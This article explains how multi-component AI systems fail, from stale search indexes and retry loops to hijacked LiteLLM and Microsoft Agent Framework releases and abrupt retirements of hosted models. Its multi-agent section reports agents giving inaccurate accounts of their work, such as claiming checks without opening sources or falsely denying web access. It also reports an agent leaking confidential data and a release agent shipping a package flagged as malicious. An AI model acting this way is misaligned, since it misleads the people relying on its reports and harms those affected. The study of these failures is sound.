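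### What went wrong in 150 incidents

The nine-day failure is one of 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy collected. Public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects for building AI systems supplied 97 of them, and anonymous companies supplied the other 53. Each incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or set off an alert to the engineer on duty. The researchers left out cloud provider outages unless the system's own design had made them worse.

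Two researchers separately recorded where each failure started, how it spread, how someone detected it and how long that took. They grouped the results into 23 failure modes in five categories. After two rounds of discussion, their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because this score was measured after the discussions, it is weaker evidence that another team would classify the incidents the same way.

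| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | index out of date or out of step with its model |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | invented answers based on poor passages |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | one slow tool holding up the rest |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | endless retries or loops |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | data changing type between components |

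Orchestration here means the software that decides which component runs next. In one incident, a tool returned a badly formed reply and this software kept retrying without lengthening the pauses between attempts, which cost $2,400 in a weekend. While the system waited for a slow tool to reply, it held memory that other requests needed, and in eight of ten such incidents it soon handled 60% to 80% fewer requests. The tools category also includes dependency drift, such as changes to a tool's data format.

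The categories overlap more than they appear to in the table, because poor retrieval often causes poor generation. An engineer who sees only the answer may blame the language model and spend days adjusting its prompt.

Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents. Health checks typically measure only whether each component is running, how fast it responds and how often it reports an error. Teams took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several AI agents, also found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error.

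The true delay is probably longer. The study includes only incidents that someone had noticed and traced to a cause, so undiscovered silent failures are missing from both the 51% and the 4.2 days. But a few very long incidents can greatly raise an average, and Paul and Nandy don't give the median.

### Five remedies

To test remedies, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components: a router for incoming questions, a search index, a module that re-ranks passages, a language model, a module that runs tools, and an orchestrator. They designed 23 faults, one for each failure mode, such as secretly swapping the embedding model or adding 200 milliseconds to a response. They ran each fault 100 times with each remedy and 100 times without it.

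| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | under 2 ms, and a 30-second pause after tripping |
| Quality gates | caught 73% of silent failures | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Isolation | affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validators | caught 81% of wrong meanings that passed format checks | 80 to 150 ms |
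| Typed interfaces | prevented 92% of integration failures | 5 to 15 ms per interface |

A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. In the test system, five failures within 30 seconds tripped it, and components that depended on the failing one then received a prepared fallback reply instead of waiting. An ordinary circuit breaker would not have helped in the embedding incident, because the index never reported a failure. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that circuit breakers also monitor quality, such as the relevance of the passages.

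A quality gate checks one component's output before it reaches the next. The gate after the search required an average similarity above 0.62, so the reported average of 0.41 would have triggered it. But this limit works only for the embedding model it was set for. The developer on OpenAI's forum had used a minimum of 0.7 with ada-002 and settled on 0.2 for 3-small. With a limit of 0.62, a correct upgrade to 3-small could trigger the gate just as the faulty upgrade would have. If the team responded by lowering the limit, the gate could miss the next real mismatch.

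A second gate compared the answer with the retrieved passages to catch invented claims. It might have missed the errors in the embedding incident, because an answer can accurately reflect an irrelevant passage. If a customer asks about refunds and the search returns the delivery policy, an answer that accurately explains how long delivery takes will still pass.

A semantic validator could catch that mistake by checking whether the answer addresses the original question. For a tool, it might check that a refund is within the range of normal payments. But it would have trouble detecting a relevant but outdated answer. If the index returned last year's refund policy, the answer would address the question and agree with the retrieved passage, yet still be wrong.

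Isolation gives each component its own share of memory, connections and permitted requests to outside services. If the tools use up their share, the search and the language model can keep running. This limits the damage from a slow or overloaded component but does nothing about wrong content.

Typed interfaces specify the kind of data each component accepts and check it at runtime. They can reject text where the next component needs a number, but a type that checks only for 1,536 numbers would have accepted the mismatched vectors. To reject them, the developers would have had to include the embedding model's name in the type, which required someone to know that the name mattered.

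These delays would add a total of about 225 to 345 milliseconds to a request that crosses five interfaces and passes through the gates and a validator. For systems that need fast replies, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background, so they alert the team without delaying the answer. Some users would then receive wrong answers before anyone reacted, but in the embedding incident, even an alert on the first evening would have saved more than a week.

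### How far to trust the figures

Paul and Nandy acknowledge several limits. The 53 company incidents came from a few organisations, and the open-source ones came mostly from users of two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Other companies might have a quite different mix of failures. They tested the remedies on one experimental system with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and never in a live service.

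The same researchers also chose the faults, the remedies and the limits that triggered the remedies. They don't report how often the gates and validators stopped good answers. The 73% catch rate is hard to judge without that figure, because a gate that rejected every answer would catch 100% of failures.

In Paul and Nandy's most striking result, systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. This baseline is weak, because many teams already retry failed requests with lengthening pauses, and Paul and Nandy didn't test that practice alone. The comparison also can't include many silent failures, because those took days just to notice in real services, while the baseline systems recovered in under half an hour on average.

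Paul and Nandy's conference slides describe these results differently from the paper. According to the paper, no single remedy addresses more than 40% of the failure modes, while the slides give 40% as the largest reduction in recovery time from any one remedy. The slides also describe comparisons between matched groups of incidents, whereas the paper describes tests with deliberate faults.

The paper's opening example contains an error, which is another reason for caution. An index rebuild supposedly changed how a system normalised its vectors, which altered the cosine similarities and made answers worse for 11 days. But normalising a vector usually means scaling it to length 1, which doesn't change its cosine similarity to other vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same cosine similarity to any third vector. The system may have used a different measure, or the rebuild may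 have changed something else.

The list of failures is more useful than the percentages. The remedies are mostly established engineering practices and will probably help, but a team should measure the benefit on its own system.

### Agents that accept each other's claims

In some systems, the modules are AI agents that exchange messages in ordinary language. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building these systems. They noted that a team of agents often did little better than a single agent on standard tests. They developed a taxonomy of failures by closely reading 150 recorded runs, on which human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and then applied it to more than 1,600 runs.

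| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
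| Verification | 23.5% | stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

Some of these 14 modes resemble failures in Paul and Nandy's study. For example, an agent that repeats a step because it fails to detect when to stop is much like an orchestrator stuck in a loop of retries. But the percentages are not comparable, because Cemri and colleagues counted failures in test runs, including ones that a company might never have noticed, while Paul and Nandy counted incidents that someone had reported and explained. The list of 14 modes also leaves out outdated indexes and mismatched vectors, because it covers how agents behave rather than the data they receive.

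Wrong checks may matter more than their share of failures suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list to compare successful and failed runs of newer models on investigation tasks. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, best distinguished the failed runs from the successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so many runs succeeded despite it. The comparison doesn't prove that better checking would have prevented the failures, since harder tasks may cause both wrong results and wrong checks.

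In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents that represent different people or companies and can't see each other's files. They ran more than 2,500 trials with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 failure modes. They found no trial in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one trial, the lead agent accepted another agent's quotes from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

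An agent's false claims about its own abilities spread in the same way. One agent could fetch web pages with a script but said it had no web access, because its browser tool was switched off. The other agents accepted this claim and stopped asking. The language model in the embedding incident similarly treated whatever the index returned as relevant.

Checks of the final result can miss such failures. In a simulated dispute over a service contract, the customer's and the supplier's agents filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

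Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on AI agents to label the runs, so they may have missed some cases of checking. Automatic labels can be unreliable; *MAESTRO* found that several AI judges disagreed about the causes of the same failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues also can't separate the effect of each model from that of the software around it, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

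Still, its recommendation is consistent with the tests of quality gates. In those tests, the system verified agents' claims only when its rules required it, for example when a program compared two sets of numbers and rejected the result if they differed too much. A warning from another agent was not enough. In one software-release task, a security agent marked a package as malicious and replied "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway because nothing in the system let that message stop a release.

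## Agent software whose packages changed, were abandoned or were taken over

Malicious packages also threaten the software that agents run on. In 2026 attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to many providers' models, and of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The releases carried the packages' real names, so ordinary updates installed them. More often, a package causes trouble because its maintainers changed or abandoned it.

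### Packages that nobody on the team chose

The online shop's developers might choose three packages for their assistant. Each package lists others it needs, and those list more. Python's installer, pip, follows the lists and downloads everything, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. Three direct dependencies can easily bring in a hundred indirect ones, and the developers may not recognise most of the names.

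The lists usually give a range of versions, such as "2.3 or later, but below 3", rather than one exact version, and pip installs the newest release that fits. By convention, maintainers raise the number before the first dot when a change could break other people's programs, so this range should allow only harmless updates. But maintainers decide for themselves what might break, and they can't know about every undocumented behavior that someone relies on. Ranges can also conflict. If one package requires a library below version 2 and another requires version 2 or later, the installation fails.

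When a project accepts a range of versions for its packages, the same source code can produce a different program from one day to the next, because a build server that reinstalls everything picks up whatever maintainers released overnight. Rare problems add up across packages as they do across a chain of modules. If a system has 100 packages, and each has a 1% chance per month of a release that breaks something, the monthly chance of at least one breakage is about 63%, assuming the breakages are independent.

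Many agents also rely on tool servers, programs that let a model perform tasks such as searching a calendar or querying a database. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024, and *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes how quickly it became a standard. The agent's software gets a list of tools from a server and passes the server's descriptions of them to the model. The model picks a tool, and the server runs it.

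Some tool servers are packages installed on the agent's own machine, with their own dependencies. Others run on their owners' computers, so the agent's developers cannot pin a version. The owner can change a tool or its description at any time without changing the address. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, concludes that the servers have ordinary weaknesses and that their instability is structural.

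### How often dependencies break agents

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, traced the causes of faults in 40 popular open-source agent projects. They collected closed bug reports and accepted fixes, then used GPT-4.1 to discard items that weren't bugs, which left 13,602. They drew a random sample of 385, with frameworks, libraries, tools and applications in the same proportions as in the full set. Two researchers read the sample in batches of 25 and worked out the categories as they went.

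| Root cause | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched data formats | 101 | 28.0% |
| Dependency drift | 79 | 21.9% |
| Complicated internal state | 51 | 14.1% |
| Unstable model interfaces | 42 | 11.6% |
| Errors that do not reach the code that should handle them | 29 | 8.0% |
| Unstable outside services | 12 | 3.3% |
| Six other causes | 47 | 13.0% |

The counts add up to 361, and the percentages are shares of that total. Dependency drift, unstable model interfaces and unstable outside services together account for 133 faults, or 37%. All three involve changes that someone else makes on their own schedule.

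One of the drift bugs stopped people from installing crewAI, a framework for teams of agents, on Windows. CrewAI required uvloop, a library that speeds up programs that handle many network connections at once. Uvloop does not support Windows, so the whole installation failed there. Developers on Linux would not have seen the problem, but an automatic test installation on each operating system would have revealed it. Python's package format lets maintainers prevent such failures by attaching a condition to a requirement, such as "except on Windows". Shah and colleagues class the bug as drift, a category that includes changes in platform support, but the packages could equally have been mismatched from the start, without any change to uvloop.

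AutoGen, another Microsoft agent framework, is a clearer example. It limited the length of requests by passing a time limit called "request_timeout" to OpenAI's Python package. When an update to that package removed the setting, AutoGen's requests failed. Shah and colleagues classify this bug under unstable model interfaces, although a package update caused it, so the split between the 21.9% and the 11.6% is partly a matter of judgement.

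Most of the drift was at least easy to notice. It caused 26 of the 28 installation errors in the sample and 18 of the 32 build errors, so more than half of the 79 drift faults stopped the software before it could do any harm. But the sample contains only faults that people reported and fixed, which favours obvious ones, as in Paul and Nandy's collection of incidents. Frameworks supplied 61% of the sample, and their maintainers have to support many operating systems and Python versions. A company that runs one agent on one kind of server would have fewer installation failures. The researchers also asked 145 developers about the fault categories, and 84% said these covered the faults they had met, which supports the list of causes but is weak evidence for the percentages.

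### Higher bills and no errors

Drift can also do harm without causing errors. From 4 to 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM disrupted prompt caching for people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through Amazon's cloud. With prompt caching, a provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next request repeats it. Every request still succeeded and the answers were correct, but LiteLLM's incident report says that the share of text coming from the cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and that affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled.

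The cause was that LiteLLM had begun to move all system instructions, including those from the middle of a conversation, to the front of the request. A cache can reuse a request only up to the first difference from the previous one, so when a new instruction was added, the provider had to process the whole conversation again.

The bills are about what one would expect. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, the average price of input at two hit rates, as a fraction of the full price, is

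90% cached: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19

45% cached: 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 ≈ 0.60

Input costs about three times as much at the lower rate. Output costs the same either way, so the total bill rises by a smaller factor. A team that monitored errors and answer quality, but not spending, would have missed the problem.

LiteLLM's maintainers accepted the blame, though they also pointed to a poorly documented change in how newer Claude models and Claude Code use system instructions. They wrote that customers use a gateway like LiteLLM so that they don't have to follow each provider's quirks. In Parnas's terms, the gateway is supposed to hide a decision that is likely to change. But its maintainers have to keep up with every provider, and a change that suits one can break another. In February 2026 they changed a setting to suit OpenAI's package, and LiteLLM began sending an empty value to vLLM, an open-source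 program for running models. vLLM rejected every embedding request from LiteLLM until a fix arrived about three hours later.

### Tool servers without a maintainer

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects on six marketplaces for MCP software and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. The figure probably overstates the problem for users, because it counts a weekend experiment the same as a server that thousands of agents call every day. It also combines abandoned software with software that was never much good. The study dates from the protocol's first year, when many people were trying it out. Still, a developer who picks a server from a marketplace can't assume that anyone maintains it.

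An abandoned server may work for a long time, until something around it changes. MCP's designers have already replaced one method of carrying messages between agents and servers. The study found 27.9% adoption of the new method, with the old one still in wide use. Abandoned servers will stay on the old method and become unreachable as agent software drops it. Many servers also share the same few packages, which the study calls a supply-chain monoculture. A flaw in one of those packages affects every server that includes it, which makes it a common-cause failure, and abandoned servers will never receive the fix.

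If a maintainer deletes a package and the registry lets someone else claim its name, every system that still requests that name will receive the new owner's code. Developers can guard against this by recording the original package's hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Different contents give a different hash, so an installer that checks it will reject the substitute. Specifying a version number does not protect against this, because the new owner also controls the version numbers.

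### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Attackers took over LiteLLM's releases in March 2026 through Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known security flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's code repositories on 19 March to point to a malicious release. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system downloaded the scanner without specifying a version and ran it.

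In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The scanner did not need these credentials but could read them. The attackers used them to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The uploads bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and its public source code remained clean.

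A company could therefore lose its passwords through Trivy without ever using it. Its developers trusted an agent framework, the framework's developers trusted LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's developers trusted Trivy. Each decision was reasonable, and running a security scanner is good practice. The company could see that it depended on the framework, and perhaps that the framework depended on LiteLLM, but not that LiteLLM depended on Trivy.

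Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. The first user report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it. LiteLLM also told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC, when the affected files had been deleted, to check their systems. That cutoff was well after the quarantine and may explain the longer estimates.

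PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Its download count also supports the figure. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, which would have been almost 3,000 a minute if they had all taken place in 40 minutes. LiteLLM's usual rate for all versions combined was about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute (15 to 20 million a week). The shorter figure may be measured from a different starting point, since InfoQ (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the package about 40 minutes after one developer reported it.

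At its usual rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded between 226,000 and 302,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. The number of affected organisations is much smaller than the number of downloads, because automatic build systems may install the same package many times a day.

McMahon, the developer in InfoQ's account, noticed the attack only because a powerful Mac had slowed almost to a standstill. Many others did not know whether they had installed the package, because it could arrive as an indirect dependency of an agent framework or a tool server. LiteLLM published scripts that searched the logs of past builds for the two version numbers. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

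The damage became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A gateway like LiteLLM makes it easy to switch between model providers, but it is an attractive target because it often holds a company's keys for several of them.

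### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in a German trade magazine, reports that they released through a private repository, signed their Docker images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish. But in the week of 19 October, they temporarily gave release rights to more people so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes to customers.

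On 21 October LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The attacker had the GitHub access tokens of three LiteLLM engineers and used one account to change the release procedure, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The altered procedure took its code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

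LiteLLM had required approval from a second person, but the attacker had that person's token too. The company said early on that all three tokens came from the logs of an internal copy of LiteLLM that was reachable from the internet. If so, this was another common-cause failure. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were wrong, so the origin of the tokens is less certain than the sequence of events.

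A signature shows which system built a package but not whether its owners wanted the release. Attackers exploited this gap in July, when they added malicious code to the repositories of AsyncAPI, a set of JavaScript tools. Microsoft (2026) explains that the project's legitimate release system then published the code with valid signatures. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed a difference in both LiteLLM attacks, but not in the AsyncAPI attack, where the malicious code was already in the source.

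Security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The official Docker images, which had protected customers in March, also carried the malicious code this time, and people who used the "latest" label continued to receive it until 14:20. Only those using an older version or the private registry for paying customers were protected.

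### Microsoft's Agent Framework

An attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI. The security company Wiz followed the attack, and *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload times as 20:35 and 21:08 UTC on 17 November. PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI blocked that version after about eight minutes.

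The framework worked normally throughout. Help Net Security reports in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) that Microsoft supplies it as several packages, and that both malicious versions still installed the genuine agent-framework-core 1.26.0. Any regression tests a developer ran on an agent after the update would have passed, because such tests check that software still does what it should and don't look for anything else it does. StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, the companies that caught the releases, examine the contents of new packages instead.

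Fast detection kept the number of downloads low. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates that people downloaded the malicious versions around 150 times, based on the package's usual rate of about 287 downloads an hour. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the attack reached far fewer machines than the LiteLLM attack in March.

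Nobody has confirmed how the attacker obtained the right to publish. Microsoft closed the framework's source repository while it investigated, and at the end of November it still couldn't say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The Finnish magazine also reports that attackers had used another Microsoft package, Durable Task, in May. For the framework's users, the closure was a little like having the package abandoned. They could stay on version 1.26.0, but they could no longer follow work on its known bugs in the public repository.

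### Automatic updates or pinned versions

In all these attacks, a system that had pinned an earlier version and did not upgrade during the attack received no malicious code. But pinning every package permanently would be a mistake, because a pinned version may have a security flaw that is discovered later. This happened with LiteLLM. In March its maintainers told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until they had checked a newer one. Dholakia and Jaffer later disclosed, in *Security Update*, a flaw in how LiteLLM's gateway checks access keys. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, which was free of the attackers' code, and 1.83.0, the first release after the attack.

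A user who pinned version 1.82.6 and forgot about it would have kept that flaw indefinitely. Automatic updates would have installed the repair in version 1.83.7, but might also have installed the malicious 1.107.0 in October.

Updates also introduce ordinary bugs. LiteLLM 1.100.0 had one that roughly doubled the size of an internal record each time a failed request was retried. At one customer, a single process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the service went down repeatedly between 7 and 9 September. The maintainers had merged a fix on 3 September, but only into the next version. Two days later they declared 1.100.0 stable with the bug still in it.

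Malicious releases and known flaws pose their greatest danger at different times. A malicious release of a popular package usually disappears within hours:

| Malicious release | How the attacker could publish | Time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | credentials stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | over 119,000 |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | three engineers' GitHub tokens | 1 h 43 min | perhaps 100,000 |
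| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | unconfirmed | 31 min and about 8 min | perhaps 150 |

(The figure for October is a rough calculation. By then LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, and it assumes that 40% to 50% of them still fetched the newest version. The true number is lower if the March attack persuaded people to pin.)

A known flaw becomes more dangerous once its fix is public, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. LiteLLM's maintainers say AI agents have made that analysis much quicker. They plan to give organisations fixes for the most serious flaws privately before publishing them, which protects those organisations but leaves everyone else with the flaws for longer.

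### Waiting a few days

The gap in timing suggests a compromise of installing new releases automatically, but only after a few days. PyPI recommends such delays, which it calls dependency cooldowns, and gives three days as an example. A three-day delay would have kept out every release in the table, with more than 69 hours to spare. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports in *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) that the security company GMO Flatt Security holds new packages for three days and says none of its customers suffered harm in October. The company sells this service, but its claim fits the timeline.

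A delay also postpones urgent fixes. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine it with a scanner for known flaws, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. This exception is sensible, but it could let in a malicious release if the tool installed the newest version to fix an older flaw. A tool could reduce that risk by choosing the oldest version that contains the fix.

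If everyone waited three days before installing new releases, security companies could still examine them, and there would be fewer victims in the meantime. In March, discovering the problems depended partly on people installing the releases, because PyPI waited for reports from users. It depended much less on them in October and November, when security companies caught the releases by examining them. But a delay offers no protection from malicious code that stays inactive for a month and passes inspection.

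Delays are useful only alongside exact records of the packages in use. PyPI recommends lock files, which list every direct and indirect package in a system with its version and hash. The common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output can't be used to detect a changed file. For the tools in a build system, PyPI advises pinning a hash of the code instead of a label. Pinning a label would not have been enough in Trivy's case, because the attackers had moved the labels to different code.

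### Mirrors, short-lived credentials and inventories

A company can also keep its own copy of the packages it has approved, known as a mirror, and block installations from anywhere else. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended this to Help Net Security after the Agent Framework attack. A mirror applies one decision to every team, including teams that forget to pin. Its value depends on how the company approves packages. The malicious Agent Framework releases would have passed a check that only confirmed a new version worked. Most companies don't have enough staff to inspect hundreds of packages carefully, so in practice a mirror often serves to enforce a delay and keep a record.

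Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do after stealing them. LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March were permanent. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the build system instead receives a fresh token for each release, and the token soon expires. LiteLLM adopted this after the attack and also began to separate testing, scanning and publishing, so that a scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials. These changes address the March attack well, but they didn't stop the October attacker, who took control of the system that receives the fresh tokens and used it to publish the release.

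The code in the malicious Agent Framework releases likewise tried to request new tokens from cloud services, although StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued them. Paulsen concludes that a build system that can request tokens needs as much protection as a password. He advises companies to delete each build environment after use, block connections to unapproved addresses, and make credentials expire within an hour. The October attack offers some support for the one-hour limit, because Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. Credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by then, although a faster attacker could have used them.

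An inventory of software components, often called a software bill of materials, lets a company check quickly whether it has a problem, though it doesn't prevent one. In March, people had to search old build logs for this information. The inventory needs to cover the tools that build the software as well as the packages inside it, since a list of LiteLLM's own contents would have omitted Trivy. It also needs to cover past builds, because a build machine may install a malicious package, have its credentials stolen and disappear within minutes. Remote tool servers are harder to record because they may change without a new version number. A team can save each server's tool descriptions and regularly check them for changes, but this won't reveal changes in the code behind them.

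Developers who use fewer outside packages have fewer to monitor. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that the AI company Mistral provides for accessing its models. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests directly over the web instead of using Mistral's package. However, this means its developers have to notice and handle every change to Mistral's interface themselves.

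## Hosted models that are retired or replaced

A company can keep using its copy of an old software package for years, but it can use a hosted model only while the provider runs it, and providers now retire models quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model. Seven weeks later it announced that from 15 December it would answer every request for Argon with a different model.

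### The moving retirement date of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025. Developers first expected to lose it on 17 June 2026, and one complained in the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* that its likely successors were still trial versions. In April 2026 Google Cloud moved the shutdown date to 16 October. Google removed the date on 3 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of edits to Google's documentation.

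On 18 September, Google (2026) limited the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. It added in its changelog that they "are not deprecated and will continue to be served until further notice". (To deprecate a model is to announce that it will be withdrawn.) Releasebot's copy of the changelog, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), shows that Google deprecated 2.5 Pro 45 days later, on 2 November. Starting on 1 December, Google planned to answer requests for 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 3.8 Flash's prices. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, found the same dates on Google's own pages in mid-November.

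The replacement had also changed. In June Google's *Gemini deprecations* page recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a customer who tested that model but left the old name in its code now gets answers from a model it never tested. TecAdmin expects 3.8 Flash to handle most tasks well but advises anyone who chose Pro for long, careful reasoning to check the results. Users of Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved down a tier, to Flash-Lite.

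Some developers lost access while the published shutdown date was still 16 October. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a user called c-endo reported that new projects got an error the documentation did not mention. A Google representative replied that the company was restricting access to preserve capacity. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers who already relied on 2.5 Flash reported similar errors, and one said their application was completely offline.

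Some companies also replaced the models behind their customers' systems early, as a precaution. Retell AI, which hosts voice agents for businesses, told a customer in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* that it had moved agents from 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash on 2 May to avoid the June shutdown, although Google Cloud had postponed that shutdown a month earlier. Retell warned that prompts tuned for the old model might need adjusting, but it had already switched its customers' agents to the new one.

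One customer, whose wellness app had to process data in Canada, wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's worldwide service. Google's email gave 20 October as the deadline, while its documentation appeared to give 16 October. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Gemini 3.8 Flash as available in Canada from 9 November, about three weeks after either date. Processing location was part of this customer's interface contract, but comparing the models' answers would not have revealed that requirement.

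### Errors, rerouting and names that move

When a provider retires a model, it must decide how to handle programs that still request it by name. OpenAI lets the requests fail. On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working on 11 December. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, will stop working the same day. TecAdmin (2026) confirms that OpenAI will not reroute requests for the retired models. A script that nobody has updated will return an error that day, and its owner can look up the cause.

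Six months is a reasonable time to prepare, but the recommended replacement for GPT-5 kept changing. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December, GPT-6.2 Sol. A team that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the summer could still switch to it, since OpenAI had not announced its retirement, but would probably have to move again sooner than if it chose a newer model.

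Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI plans to stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027. Eight days later, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it. Customers can repeat the training on a newer model only if OpenAI offers fine-tuning for it, and they have to do so before the platform closes. Customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost the option in July.

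Rerouting avoids the outage. When Google sends a request for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, the program usually keeps running, and a monitor that counts errors detects nothing. But the new model may phrase its answers differently, take longer or cost more. In the online shop, a model that wrote refund amounts in a new format could cause silent failures from its first day. Google now decides which model handles requests for "gemini-2.5-pro", even for customers who chose that name because it was a pinned version.

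Rerouting is safest when the two models are interchangeable. In November Google rerouted requests for a preview of its embedding model to the finished version and told customers not to rebuild their indexes, because both models used the same vector space. If the spaces had differed, rerouting would have mismatched questions and documents, as happened in the nine-day search failure.

Argon's replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the same interface and price per token, but Google warns that Carbon can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks. Google advises customers to review their spending limits and timeouts before 15 December. A program that waits 60 seconds for an answer might give up too early with Carbon, even if it worked with Argon.

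The outcome also depends on where a customer buys access. Google Cloud sells the same models under a separate policy and typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired one. In mid-November, Google Cloud still offered Gemini 3.7 Flash, more than five weeks after Google's developer service started rerouting requests for that model.

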